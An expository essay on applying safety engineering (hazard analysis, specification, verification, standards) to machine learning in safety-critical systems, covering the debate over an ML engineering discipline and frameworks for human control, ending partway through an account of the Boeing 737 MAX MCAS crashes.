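# Engineering discipline for machine learning in safety-critical systems: specification, testing and human control

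## Safety engineering and why learned software does not fit it

Safety engineering is the discipline of building machines so that they do not injure people. Safety engineers work on safety-critical systems, whose failure can kill or injure people or severely damage property or the environment. Examples include aircraft, reactors, railway signals, ventilators and car brakes. Over several decades, safety engineers have settled on a routine of working out how the system could cause harm, writing down what it must and must not do, building it, and checking the result against what they wrote.

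In machine learning, developers collect examples and let an algorithm adjust the numbers inside a mathematical model until its outputs match the examples well enough. A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from this fitting rather than from a programmer's instructions. Such components now analyse medical scans and detect pedestrians for self-driving cars, but several steps of the safety engineer's routine do not work on them.

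Commercial aviation shows what traditional safety engineering can achieve. According to the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), the fatality risk on commercial jets in 2022 was 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, a person could fly every day for about 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, compiles this statistic and weights each crash by the share of people on board who died, so a crash that kills half of them counts as one half. For jets and turboprops together, the figure rose from 0.06 in 2024 to 0.17 in 2025, and two crashes accounted for over 77 percent of the deaths on board in 2025. Because accidents are so rare, the annual figure varies widely and the longer trend is more informative. Airlines had one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one per 5.6 million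 in 2021–2025. Pilot training, air traffic control and accident investigation also contribute to this record, and the figures do not separate their effects from those of careful design.

### Hazard, risk and the whole system

Harm is injury to people, damage to their health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a state of the system in which an accident can happen. A delivery robot that is going too fast and has not detected the pedestrian ahead is in a hazardous state, even if the pedestrian steps aside in time. Risk combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is, which lets engineers compare the risk of a reactor meltdown with that of a car crash. Tolerable risk is the level that society accepts in a given setting, and a system counts as safe when its risk is below that level.

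Safety in this sense is never absolute, and the tolerable level of risk depends on the use and the era. The National Academies point out that the tolerable risk for the same aircraft differs between airline and military service, and that the Wright brothers accepted dangers that nobody would accept today. Engineers cannot derive the right level alone and have to settle it with companies, regulators and the public. Setting it too high leads to deaths, and setting it too low keeps useful inventions off the market.

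Safety is also a property of a whole system in its surroundings, and people often confuse it with the reliability of the parts. A chapter titled *Safety*, in a Carnegie Mellon textbook on software with machine learning, uses a tank of flammable gas to explain the difference. Thicker walls make the tank more reliable because it bursts less often. But when it does burst, the pressure may be much higher and the explosion worse. A valve that releases gas at a moderate pressure makes the system safer, even with thinner, less reliable walls.

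### From hazard to finished machine

IEC (2004), an introductory guide by the International Electrotechnical Commission, which publishes the main general standard in this field, illustrates the routine with a machine that has a rotating blade. A solid hinged cover sits over the blade, and a worker lifts the cover to clean underneath.

Engineers start with a hazard analysis, which lists the ways the machine could hurt someone. In this case, a hand could reach the blade while it is still turning. They conclude that the brake must come on before the cover has been lifted more than 5 mm, and that the blade must then stop within one second. A risk assessment determines how dependable the brake has to be, based on whether a failure would bruise a hand or amputate it and whether workers lift the cover many times a day or less than once a month.

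The two analyses together give a specification, a written statement of what a system must and must not do that is precise enough to check the system against. The blade's specification requires that when the cover rises by 5 mm or more, the motor must lose power and the brake must stop the blade within one second. It also requires this function to reach the second of four grades of dependability.

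Engineers then design and build the system, with a switch on the cover, a circuit, a motor and a brake. Verification is checking that a system meets its specification, so someone lifts the cover 5 mm and times how long the blade takes to stop. Validation is checking that the system, as specified, is safe and fit for its real purpose. A machine can pass verification and still fail validation. For example, if cleaners use a thin scraper that fits under a cover raised by 4 mm, someone can still get hurt even though the guard meets its specification.

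Monitoring begins after delivery, because brakes wear. Change control also starts to matter then. It sets which modifications people may make to an approved system and what testing those modifications require. For example, a heavier blade takes longer to stop, so whoever fits one has to time the stop again.

Engineers draw this sequence as a V and call it the V-model. Requirements and design run down the left arm, from the whole machine to its parts. Implementation is at the bottom, and verification and validation run up the right arm, back to the whole machine. The V-model is meant to catch mistakes early, because a wrong requirement costs far more to fix once the machine is built. The engineers' findings hold only within the operational domain, the conditions (places, weather, users, patients) for which they designed the system. Carmakers usually call this the "operational design domain".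 In many industries, the builder gathers the results into a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

Standards make the routine uniform across companies. The general standard, IEC 61508, covers electrical and programmable equipment in any industry. Engineers using it assign each safety function a safety integrity level from SIL 1 to SIL 4. At higher levels, dangerous failures must be less likely, which usually means more redundancy and stricter testing. The blade's brake is SIL 2. The National Academies suggest traffic lights as an example of SIL 1 and an airliner's electronic flight controls as an example of SIL 4. Carmakers use their own standard, ISO 26262. In aviation, DO-178C grades airborne software from level E, where a failure has no effect on safety, to level A, where a failure can bring down the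 aircraft. A later standard for cars, ISO 21448, covers systems that work as intended but meet a situation beyond their abilities.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Most of the older tools assume that an accident starts when a part fails or a person makes a mistake. The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, argues that this assumption no longer covers enough accidents. Software does not wear out, but it can cause an accident by doing what its developers intended in a setting where that is unsafe. Leveson therefore treats safety as a control problem. At every level, from the valve to the operator, the manager and the regulator, someone or something has to keep the system within safe limits and needs accurate information to do so.

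She works through the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance and warming it with a liquid, ethylbenzene. Everyone believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst pellets inside. Scientists had once shown this in a test, but the composition of the pellets had since changed and nobody had repeated the test. They did react, and gas built up. An automatic device then closed the line to the flare to keep liquid out of it, as designed, but this also trapped the gas. Pressure rose faster than the relief valves could release it, and the reactor blew up, although no safety device had failed before then.

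The operators added heat when the reactor was already too hot and did not respond to alarms. But they had no training in start-ups, they thought the alarms were normal, and their displays did not show how fast the temperature was rising. Managers had let operators without the right experience write the start-up instructions. Government inspectors mostly checked that the company had the right documents.

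Leveson also promotes her own method of hazard analysis, and by her account very few scientific comparisons with older methods exist. In the one she rates highest, at a fertilizer plant, an expert team using the industry's usual technique recommended 436 actions but missed a valve requirement that later played a part in a hydrogen fire. One plant is weak evidence for preferring her method in general. Her point about causes holds regardless, because better components would not have prevented the Moerdijk accident.

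Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, applies the same reasoning to AI. If operators' mistakes come largely from their surroundings, adding a person to an automated system does not by itself make it safe. Human oversight means that a person can monitor a system and correct, override or stop it. One way it fails is through automation bias, the tendency of people to follow an automated recommendation even when it is wrong.

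### Where learned components break the sequence

The steps used for the blade guard are hard to apply to a component that finds pedestrians in camera images, starting with the specification. Nobody knows how to describe in terms of pixels what a pedestrian looks like, so developers use labelled images as the specification. The National Academies stress that it will always be incomplete, because no one can collect every possible input. Engineers have to assume that the component behaves sensibly on inputs that lie between the examples. The examples may also specify something that nobody intended. One system for telling bears from dogs turned out to rely heavily on snow in the background.

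Tracing requirements into the finished software also becomes harder. Under DO-178C, engineers link each requirement to the code that carries it out, and they remove code that meets no requirement, since it might do something unexpected in flight. Most current machine learning uses neural networks, made of layers of simple computing units joined by numerical weights. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at two helicopter makers and an avionics company, point out that people cannot interpret these weights. This limits how directly engineers can link a requirement to the part of the network that meets it. They add that a standard measure of thorough testing becomes useless. Testers of ordinary software record how much of the code their tests have run, and code that was never run points to a gap. In a neural network, every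 input exercises all the units to some degree, so a single test can score 100 percent.

Even for ordinary software, Leveson traces most losses to wrong or missing requirements. But a wrong requirement is written down, so a reviewer can object to it.

Then there are the errors. Training reduces the number of mistakes and rarely brings it to zero. Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety*, give the textbook definition of the true error of a model h. It is the probability that h gives a wrong answer on an input x, with correct answer y, drawn from the distribution D of inputs:

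R(h) = Pr₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼D [ h(x) ≠ y ]

Nobody can compute this, because nobody has access to the whole of D. Developers estimate it as the share of wrong answers on m test examples:

R̂(h) = (1/m) × (number of test examples i for which h(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ)

Engineers can use the estimate to judge safety in use only if the test examples come from the same distribution as real use and m is large enough for the error rate in question. The National Academies compare an error rate of 5 percent on ImageNet, a well-known collection of labelled photographs, with the failure rates below 10⁻⁹ that engineers expect of critical subsystems, a ratio of fifty million to one. The comparison is rough, because most mislabelled photographs would hurt nobody and a few bad video frames need not make a car crash, but testing alone cannot close a gap of anything like that size. To show with 95 percent confidence that a failure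 rate is below one in a billion, a tester needs about three billion independent trials without a failure. The same arithmetic applies to conventional software, but its engineers compensate with written requirements, reviews and traceability. That kind of evidence is hard to produce for a learned component.

An average also does not show which cases a model gets wrong. Training that minimises total mistakes favours common cases over rare ones. If one image in a thousand shows a person in a wheelchair, a detector that misses all of them can still be right on 99.9 percent of images.

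The conditions of use may differ from the training data. Engineers call this distribution shift. Developers may have left out part of the operational domain, such as stop signs in heavy snow, or trained on simulations that do not quite match the road. Sometimes only the mix of cases changes. For example, a hospital that treats military veterans or rural patients may adopt an imaging system trained on data from a university hospital. Cases that were rare in training are now common, and the error rate rises even though the software has not changed.

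New things also appear on public roads and in hospitals, such as a new type of vehicle or a new disease. A cautious system would detect them and slow down or call for help. However, the detector is usually learned too, and it can miss a new object that differs from known ones in a feature that never varied in training. A detector that checks whether a car has left its operational domain has a similar weakness when it relies on learned vision.

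Formal verification might look like a way around so much testing. It is a mathematical proof that a property holds for every input in a stated range. For neural networks researchers often try to prove robustness, which says that a model f gives the same answer for an input x and for every input x′ within a small distance ε of it:

if d(x, x′) < ε, then f(x′) = f(x)

Robustness matters because tiny changes to an input can flip a network's answer. Researchers have altered a photograph of a school bus, invisibly to the human eye, so that a network labelled it an ostrich. A proof of robustness would rule out such flips around a given image, but it would not show that the original answer was right. The National Academies report that the available proof methods cover only narrow classes of change and do not scale to large networks. According to Mohseni and colleagues, proof is much easier for small,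 simple models that use only a few sensor readings.

Mohseni and colleagues cite an analysis in which most software safety methods for cars still applied to machine learning, though about 40 percent did not. Safety is a property of the whole system, so a system can be safe even if one of its components is unreliable. The textbook chapter advises engineers to treat every learned model as unreliable and to design the rest of the system so that the model's mistakes do no harm, much as the valve protects the gas tank. The National Academies propose changes to each stage of the V-model for the same purpose.

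Standards bodies and regulators are moving slowly. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the likely date for the next edition of IEC 61508. Part of the draft, on the website of the British standards body BSI, covers one class of AI techniques outright and a second class only with extra requirements from a companion document. In aviation, Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the European regulator, EASA, will at first accept learned components only below the two most critical levels, and only if their training ends before they enter service. The American regulator, the FAA, began with a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that suggests a cruising altitude. The pilot decides whether to follow the suggestion, so the company and the regulator could work out what evidence such software needs without much risk to a flight.

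## The argument that machine learning needs an engineering discipline

One response to these difficulties is to keep learned components out of dangerous systems. Another, which several researchers have proposed since about 2016, is to make machine learning an engineering discipline with written requirements, tests that check those requirements, and known limits. A dispute at a conference brought this idea to a wide audience.

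### The alchemy dispute

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi of Google accepted an award at NIPS, the main machine learning conference, for a paper he had published ten years earlier with Ben Recht of the University of California, Berkeley. Rahimi told the audience that machine learning had become alchemy (Synced, 2017). He meant that researchers had many tricks that worked but few explanations of why. According to Live Science's *Google AI Expert*, he thought alchemy was fine for photo-sharing services, but people were now building systems that mattered far more.

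One of his examples concerned gradient descent, the standard training method, which repeatedly adjusts a model's weights to reduce its errors. Computers round off as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), Rahimi and Recht pointed to cases where this alone dramatically changed the result of training. They also corrected another example from the talk, which a colleague had traced to an ordinary software bug. They wanted controlled experiments more than theorems, and they did not want the field to slow down. A 2018 *Science* news article, reposted by the blog Awesome Capital (2018), lists some of the experiments they and their colleagues proposed, such as deleting parts of an algorithm one at a time to learn what each does and checking whether a gain in one area comes with a loss in another.

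Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, disagreed in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He replied that working inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them. People built telescopes before they had a theory of optics, and steam engines before thermodynamics. He also thought the criticism was dangerous. Researchers had once neglected neural networks for more than ten years, even though the networks worked well, because nobody could prove that their training would succeed.

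This is a good defence of research without theory, even if "almost always" goes too far (physicists predicted radio waves before anyone built a transmitter). It is a much weaker defence of deployment. Early steam boilers exploded and killed people, and they became safer largely through pressure tests, safety valves and inspection. These measures didn't require a complete theory or stop anyone from inventing better engines. A person can therefore accept everything LeCun says about invention and still want evidence of where a system fails before it steers a car. LeCun was responding to Rahimi and Recht's talk, which was mostly about research habits. Recht made the point about deployment more directly in the *Science* article, where he said that building reliable systems requires knowing where they fail.

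### Jordan's ultrasound

Michael I. Jordan, a statistician and computer scientist at Berkeley, argued for an engineering discipline in his essay *Artificial Intelligence: The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet*, posted online in 2018 and published in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in 2019. The essay begins with a prenatal scan about fourteen years earlier, when a geneticist saw white spots around the heart of the fetus that Jordan's wife was carrying. The geneticist told the couple that the spots were a marker for Down syndrome and that the risk was now 1 in 20. Amniocentesis, a test of the fluid around the fetus, could settle the question, but it had a roughly 1 in 300 chance of killing the fetus.

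Jordan found that the link between spots and Down syndrome came from a British study about a decade old, and that the hospital's machine had a higher resolution than the one in the study. He concluded that many of the spots were probably noise that the older machine would not have shown. The geneticist then recalled that diagnoses had gone up when the new machine arrived. The couple declined the test, and their daughter was born healthy.

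The story is an anecdote, and it involved no learned component. Jordan inferred, without a count, that thousands of couples got similar news the same day and that some fetuses died needlessly. The mechanism is still distribution shift, because people applied a statistical rule to a different kind of data from the kind used to establish it. Under ordinary change control, someone would have checked the marker again when the scanner changed, just as someone times the brake when a saw gets a heavier blade, but nobody had that job. Jordan compared the situation to the time before civil engineering, when people put up bridges and some of them fell down. He wrote that the field lacked an engineering discipline with principles of analysis and design.

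The journal printed a set of replies. In *Some Reflections on Michael Jordan's article "Artificial Intelligence"*, Grosz (2019) endorsed the call for a discipline but thought that Jordan had left out a lesson from history and a crucial dimension of the engineering. The statistician David Donoho suggested the phrase "recycled intelligence", according to Conversable Economist's *Is AI Just Recycled Intelligence, Which Needs Economics to Help It Along?* (2019). On this view, the systems reuse people's judgements, so it is important to know who made them and under what conditions. The psychologist Stephen José Hanson disagreed with Jordan's title and wrote a rebuttal. AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021) brought him and Jordan together to discuss AI as an engineering discipline.

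In a 2023 lecture, Jordan still called the field "emerging" and said in the slides that autonomy should be "a secondary goal at best" because of its dangers (Jordan, 2023). The National Academies have since concluded that a new discipline is needed. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (Alur, Durrett and colleagues, 2025) notes that the predictions of today's complex models come with no safety guarantees.

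### The argument in four premises

None of these authors sets the argument out formally, but it comes to something like this:

1. Systems with learned components can cause grave harm.
2. A good average accuracy does not limit that harm.
3. Other fields reduced comparable harm through specification, testing and control.
4. Those methods can be carried over to machine learning.

If all four hold, developers of such systems should work the way other safety engineers do.

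The claim about grave harm is true of only a minority of uses. Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, separates applications such as medical diagnosis and prison sentencing from applications such as choosing a news story for a web page or compressing a video stream. A badly chosen news story is a nuisance, and the site can test its method on billions of clicks. So the argument does not justify regulating machine learning as a whole.

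Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, ranks software by how bad a failure would be and by how unlikely a person is to notice trouble and step in. She warns that people give successful products new responsibilities, which moves the products up both scales. Somebody therefore has to reassess a harmless tool when its use changes.

### What average accuracy leaves out

Taken literally, the claim about accuracy is too strong. Suppose that only wrong predictions do harm and that no single error costs more than C. Then the true error R(h), the probability of a wrong answer, does give a limit:

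expected harm per prediction ≤ C × R(h)

If a model is wrong 1 percent of the time and its worst error is a death, its accuracy score establishes only that it causes at most one death per hundred predictions. That limit is too high to be useful to any hospital. The real rate may be thousands of times lower, but the accuracy score isn't enough to determine whether it is.

Varshney explains why the limit is so loose. Training usually minimises an abstract distance between the predicted and the correct answer, which doesn't account for who gets hurt. The probabilities may also be unknown. He defines safety as reducing both risk, where the probabilities are known, and epistemic uncertainty, where missing knowledge leaves them unknown. Minimising average error addresses only risk. In regions with few or no training examples, the model's answer depends on assumptions built into the algorithm.

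A model's observed error rate also gets reliably close to its average only over many cases. If a doctor uses a model with a 1 percent error rate on 20 patients, the chance of at least one error is about 18 percent (1 − 0.99²⁰). The risk of a single error matters far more to those patients than to a website with a billion visitors.

Correct predictions can also do harm. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) cites a model that American health providers used to pick out patients for extra care. (AUC is a common score for how well a model separates two classes.) The model's developers used a patient's past costs as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. Less money is spent on Black patients than on others with the same conditions, so the model underestimated Black patients' needs, and it could have done so even if it had predicted costs perfectly.

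### Whether engineering discipline made other fields safe

The usual evidence for this argument is the safety record of commercial aviation. Careful engineering was not the only cause of that record, but it would be surprising if written requirements and testing had contributed little, since accident investigators often find a missing requirement or a skipped test.

Kroll and colleagues describe two cases that complicate this argument. Boeing had all of aviation's standards, yet it put a new subsystem into the 737 MAX 8 with too little safety work. The company argued to regulators that the subsystem had performed well in a military tanker, the KC-46. The airliner's version differed in important ways, Boeing did not tell pilots about the differences, and fatal crashes followed. As in Jordan's ultrasound story, people relied on evidence from one machine to judge another, but aviation already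 had the discipline Jordan was asking for. In the second case, people trusted the design of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that killed and injured patients in the 1980s, so much that they discounted reports of accidents.

Kroll and colleagues conclude that procedures reduce risk only where the organisation wants to hear bad news. They recommend senior safety staff, rewards for habitual critics and honest reviews after near misses. Their cases show that a company can complete safety engineering paperwork without making its systems safe. But because they chose cases that ended in disaster, they cannot show how often the same procedures prevented one.

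### Carrying the methods over

Varshney takes four strategies that engineers use across many industries and looks for a counterpart to each in machine learning.

| Strategy | Older example | Counterpart in machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Inherently safe design | An airship without hydrogen | Models that people can interpret; no inputs that lack a causal link to the outcome |
| Safety reserves | A beam that can carry more than its planned load | Training for the worst plausible conditions |
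| Safe fail | An electrical fuse | A model that declines to answer and passes the case to a person |
| Procedural safeguards | Audits, training, posted warnings | Interfaces that warn users; open code and data |

The safety reserve can be written as a formula. Let θ stand for whatever the developers do not know, such as the true mix of patients. Let R(h, θ) be the error of model h under θ, and R*(θ) the error of the best model they could have built had they known θ. They then choose the h that minimises

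max over θ of [ R(h, θ) − R*(θ) ]

so that the model is never much worse than the best one, whatever θ turns out to be. The difficulty is that somebody has to list the possible values of θ. A bridge designer can measure lorries, but a developer who never thought of a new kind of scanner will not have included it.

Varshney points out that declining to answer has a similar weakness. Models usually count as unsure when an input lies close to the boundary between two answers. But an input unlike anything in training can lie far from the boundary, so the model looks confident when it has no basis for an answer. He recommends that a person examine any case with a rare combination of features. Varshney's paper contains no experiments, and its mapping is best read as a list of areas to investigate.

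Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019), who work at the Japanese car parts maker DENSO, go through the development process step by step in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*. They find that learned models lack a requirements specification, a design specification, interpretability (people cannot follow how the model reaches its answer) and robustness. They compared these gaps with an existing standard for software quality and found that the missing requirements and the lack of robustness were the most serious.

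To remedy the missing requirements, Kuwajima and colleagues propose that the customer and the developer agree on the conditions the test data must cover before it is collected. Developers normally gather one pool of data and split it into a training part and a test part. The two parts resemble each other, but nobody knows whether either resembles real road conditions. In the proposal's example, 40 percent of the test images show fine days, 30 percent fine nights, 20 percent rainy days and 10 percent rainy nights. On a fine day with many people about, the model must recognise 90 percent of pedestrians and 80 percent of vehicles. On a rainy night, it must recognise 85 percent of each.

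This is a real specification because a model can fail it. The percentages are illustrative, but stricter ones would still be averages within each condition and could hide rare cases. Adding conditions helps until there are too many. One catalogue of things that can go wrong in computer vision has 1,469 entries, and twenty yes-or-no conditions make more than a million combinations.

So the methods carry over in a weaker form. Developers can write requirements for data, build in margins and plan for failure, but they do not get the assurance they would have with a blade guard, where one measured requirement covers everything the guard has to do.

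### Can anyone specify an open world?

Some critics think the problem is deeper than a shortage of conditions. A road or a hospital ward is an open world, where no list of situations is ever complete, and people have never put into words much of what they expect of a system. Shaw describes visiting a chemical plant that had just moved its operators into a central control room. The room gave them data from the whole plant, but experienced operators had been catching problems early by noticing a new smell or a change of sound as they walked around, and nobody had thought to list smells as a requirement. This problem is acute for language models. Stoica and colleagues, in *Specifications* (2024), observe that most tasks people give these models are ambiguous, partly because people describe the tasks in ordinary language. When a task is ambiguous, there is no firm basis for checking whether the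 answer is right.

Safety engineering can do a lot with partial specifications, although the objection is correct about complete ones. One way is to restrict the system to some of the situations a human operator could handle. *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (Mattioli, Delaborde and colleagues, 2022) describes this as the usual way to make checking feasible. The restriction makes the system less useful, and it requires a way to detect when the system leaves its limits.

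Another way is to specify the harm to be avoided and define the task only loosely. Engineers who cannot define a pedestrian can still require that a car always be able to stop within the stretch of road it has found to be clear. Radar can help judge whether the road is clear without recognising what an obstacle is. Cameras with learned vision usually supply some of the rest of that judgement, so this approach narrows the gap in the specification but does not close it.

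Specifications can also grow. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a "living" specification that links each requirement to its source, to the tests that exercise it and to the checks that enforce it during operation. Engineers could then revise it when tests or use reveal conditions that nobody had foreseen. Aviation has long improved its rules after accidents. This approach is sensible as long as most unforeseen conditions are discovered through testing or near misses, rather than through deaths among the public.

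Shaw concludes that developers should aim for "sufficient correctness" and decide how much confidence the use requires in each important property. That seems right, and it changes the question from whether engineers can specify everything to whether they have specified enough for a particular use.

### A better process or a different technology

People who accept the argument still disagree about what to build. Some would keep today's learned models and improve the engineering process around them. Mattioli and colleagues, writing for a French research programme that includes the electronics group Thales and the car-parts maker Valeo, describe one such process. Engineers start from the operational domain and derive requirements for the data and the model, with numerical tolerances. They describe each data sample by attributes such as weather to check coverage, then train, test, deploy and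 monitor the model. Mattioli and colleagues do not show that the process makes products safer, and they acknowledge that a convincing test might need millions of samples.

The supporting tools are also incomplete. By 2026, standards aimed directly at AI existed, including ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles and UL 4600 for autonomous products. But *Integrating High-Level Requirements to Low-Level Tests with Machine-Readable V&V Specifications* (2026) finds that existing guides to testing machine learning cover what to test and document, and that none defines a machine-checkable chain from a requirement to a test result.

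The other camp wants different technology. In *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, a report for the New Lines Institute, a Washington think tank, Carchidi (2026) argues that organisations have been adapting to unreliable models and that the models should change instead. He asks the US government to coordinate about $1.5 billion of research on neuro-symbolic AI for safety-critical uses over five years, starting with $200 million in the first. Such systems combine neural networks with symbolic AI, in which people write knowledge as explicit rules. He also wants a national research institute for one area of application, at $80 million to $100 million over five years.

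Carchidi's main evidence is a set of planning tests in which a system must work out how to stack blocks. OpenAI's o1-preview, a language model from 2024, solved 97.8 percent of the standard problems but only 23.63 percent of those that needed at least 20 steps. Fast Downward, a symbolic planner, solved all of them. The o1-preview scores are out of date, because current language models are far more capable. His more durable point is that the planner's method guarantees correct plans, which a high test score does not.

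Fast Downward's plans are guaranteed correct only relative to the formal description it is given of the blocks and the permitted moves. A person can write such a description for blocks in an afternoon, but nobody has written one for a busy street, which is why developers turned to learning. Carchidi himself quotes critics of a US military programme in which rule-based AI was central. They warned in 1984 that computerised systems would act inappropriately in situations their designers had not anticipated.

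Carchidi rejects the suggestion that engineers could wall off an unreliable model, arguing that the model loses most of its value if its outputs no longer matter to the system. But a model can be useful even when something else can overrule it. Software that suggests a cruising altitude helps a pilot who can ignore it, and a learned detector can improve a car's driving while a simpler device keeps the power to brake. Carchidi answers the objection that neuro-symbolic AI is unproven by conceding that it may fail and defending the funding as a hedge, small beside what companies spend on machine learning. That is a reasonable case for funding research, but it gives a hospital or an airline no reason to wait for the results before improving its own process, and the new technology would need much of the same process anyway. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*,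 itself a neuro-symbolic research agenda, puts the difficulty of obtaining specifications first on its list of challenges.

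## What it takes for a person to control an automated system

Designers of dangerous systems usually promise that a person can overrule the system, whatever technology it uses. The reactor at Moerdijk exploded even though its operators had controls in front of them, so access to controls is evidently not enough. Researchers have tried to identify what else a person needs.

### Automation and control as separate scales

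In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described ten levels of automation. At level 1, the computer offers no help and the person makes every decision. At level 5, it carries out a suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. At level 10, it makes every decision and acts without the person's input. On this scale, more automation always means less human control. The Society of Automotive Engineers' six levels for self-driving cars have the same trade-off.

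The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, thinks this picture misleads designers. He puts automation on one axis and human control on another, so that a machine can have a lot of both. A phone camera sets the focus and exposure and corrects for shaky hands, while the photographer chooses the subject and the moment and can tap the screen to refocus. He also works through four designs for a device that gives a hospital patient pain medicine:

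| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | The patient squeezes a trigger for a dose; a lock blocks another for 6 to 10 minutes | The patient squeezes a trigger; sensors and machine learning set a safe dose, and staff monitor the pumps |
| **Low human control** | A drip delivers a fixed amount | The machine chooses the doses from body sensors |

The weakness of the fully automatic pump is that no body sensor measures how much pain the patient feels. For complex, poorly understood tasks, Shneiderman prefers designs with high levels of both automation and human control. He accepts that an airbag must deploy without human input, and that people can have too much control as well as too little. Pilots, for instance, cannot engage reverse thrust until a gauge in the landing gear shows that the aircraft is on the ground.

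The two axes, human control and automation, are less independent than they look. For any single decision at a given moment, either the person or the machine makes the final choice, and the old scale describes that quite well. Control and automation can both be high only because a task contains many decisions, which designers can divide between the person and the machine. Shneiderman also gives no way to measure either quantity and lists such measures as a direction for research. His framework can help someone sketch a design, but an inspector could not use it to decide whether a design passes.

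How to divide the decisions is the subject of a later essay by Shneiderman (2022), in *Ensuring Human Control over AI-Infused Systems*. It contains four ideas, all of which fit an airliner:

- **Degree of control.** People choose how much help they want with each task. A pilot can fly by hand, let the autopilot hold an altitude, or let it follow the whole route.
- **Shared control.** The person handles some parts of a task and the computer handles others. The pilot selects a new altitude, and the autopilot works out how to move the control surfaces to get there.
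- **Time frames of control.** Automatic systems adjust the engines every millisecond, and pilots control the aircraft minute by minute. Ground controllers and airline managers change flight plans from hour to hour, and managers use recorded engine data to plan maintenance from week to week.
- **Evolution of control.** The division shifts as the equipment improves and people learn to use it. Early autopilots mainly kept an aircraft level and on course, and airliners began to land automatically only in the 1960s.

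The time frames matter most for safety. No one can react within a millisecond, but a person can still control an aircraft's engines by grounding the aircraft when its data look wrong.

### Meaningful human control

Philosophers came to the same problem through the debate on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. According to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), the campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on British weapons, and it became a central theme of United Nations talks in 2014. Governments broadly accept the goal but have not agreed on a definition. Such control is partly meant to avoid responsibility gaps, which *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) describes as cases where nobody can be held morally responsible for what a system does.

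The best-known account is Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They observe that a person can be "in the loop" without having control. Someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on, for example, has neither the information nor the options to influence what happens. They propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing.

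Tracking means that the system responds to the human reasons that matter in the situation, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. For the facts, they borrow a test from the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Let P be a fact such as "there are children near the target". Then:

- if P were true, the system would register P;
- if P were false, the system would not register P.

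The system's behaviour must also be such that it would change if the relevant people's reasons changed. This requirement is demanding because it covers situations that have not occurred. A classifier for bears and dogs that relies on snow in the background fails it even if it labels every test photograph correctly.

The people whose reasons a system should respond to need not include its operator. A self-driving car should follow the traffic rules society has set, even if its occupant interprets them differently. The reasons also need not be good. A commander who knowingly uses a crude weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it and is to blame for the result.

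Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system can understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be able to see that others may justly hold them responsible. They need not be acting when the harm occurs. For example, a drunk driver may be unable to control the car during a crash, but the responsibility traces back to the decision to drink before driving.

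Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how meaningful human control can fail without anyone intending harm. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Then nobody both understands the weapon and feels responsible for its use, so it is outside meaningful human control.

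This account leaves many questions open, including which reasons count and how reliably a system must respond to them. Those are choices about values, like the choice of a tolerable level of risk. The account does explain why a company cannot create control merely by naming a responsible person.

Neither Shneiderman nor the two philosophers provide a checklist for the person on duty, but their work suggests one. Someone controls a system in use only if they have all of the following:

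- **Information:** they know what the system is doing and can tell when it is going wrong.
- **Time:** they can work out what to do and do it before the harm occurs.
- **Competence:** they have the skill and the practice to take over.
- **Authority:** the rules and the machine both let them overrule it.
- **A working means of intervention:** the switch or lever has the intended effect.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

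Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX 8 airliner, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. The crashes are a good test of these conditions because the faulty automation, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), followed fixed rules and contained no machine learning.

The new model's larger engines tended to push the nose up in some conditions, and Boeing added MCAS to counteract this. MCAS operated when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. If the angle between the wing and the oncoming air exceeded a threshold, it moved the horizontal stabilizer, a small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS relied on only one at a time.

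Indonesia and Ethiopia led the investigations. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took part and summarised their preliminary reports in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). On Lion Air flight 610, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. MCAS pushed the nose down, and the pilots brought it back up with switches on their control wheels. This did not turn MCAS off, and it started again five seconds later if the high reading persisted. It did so more than 20 times in six minutes, until the crew no longer fully countered it and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea.

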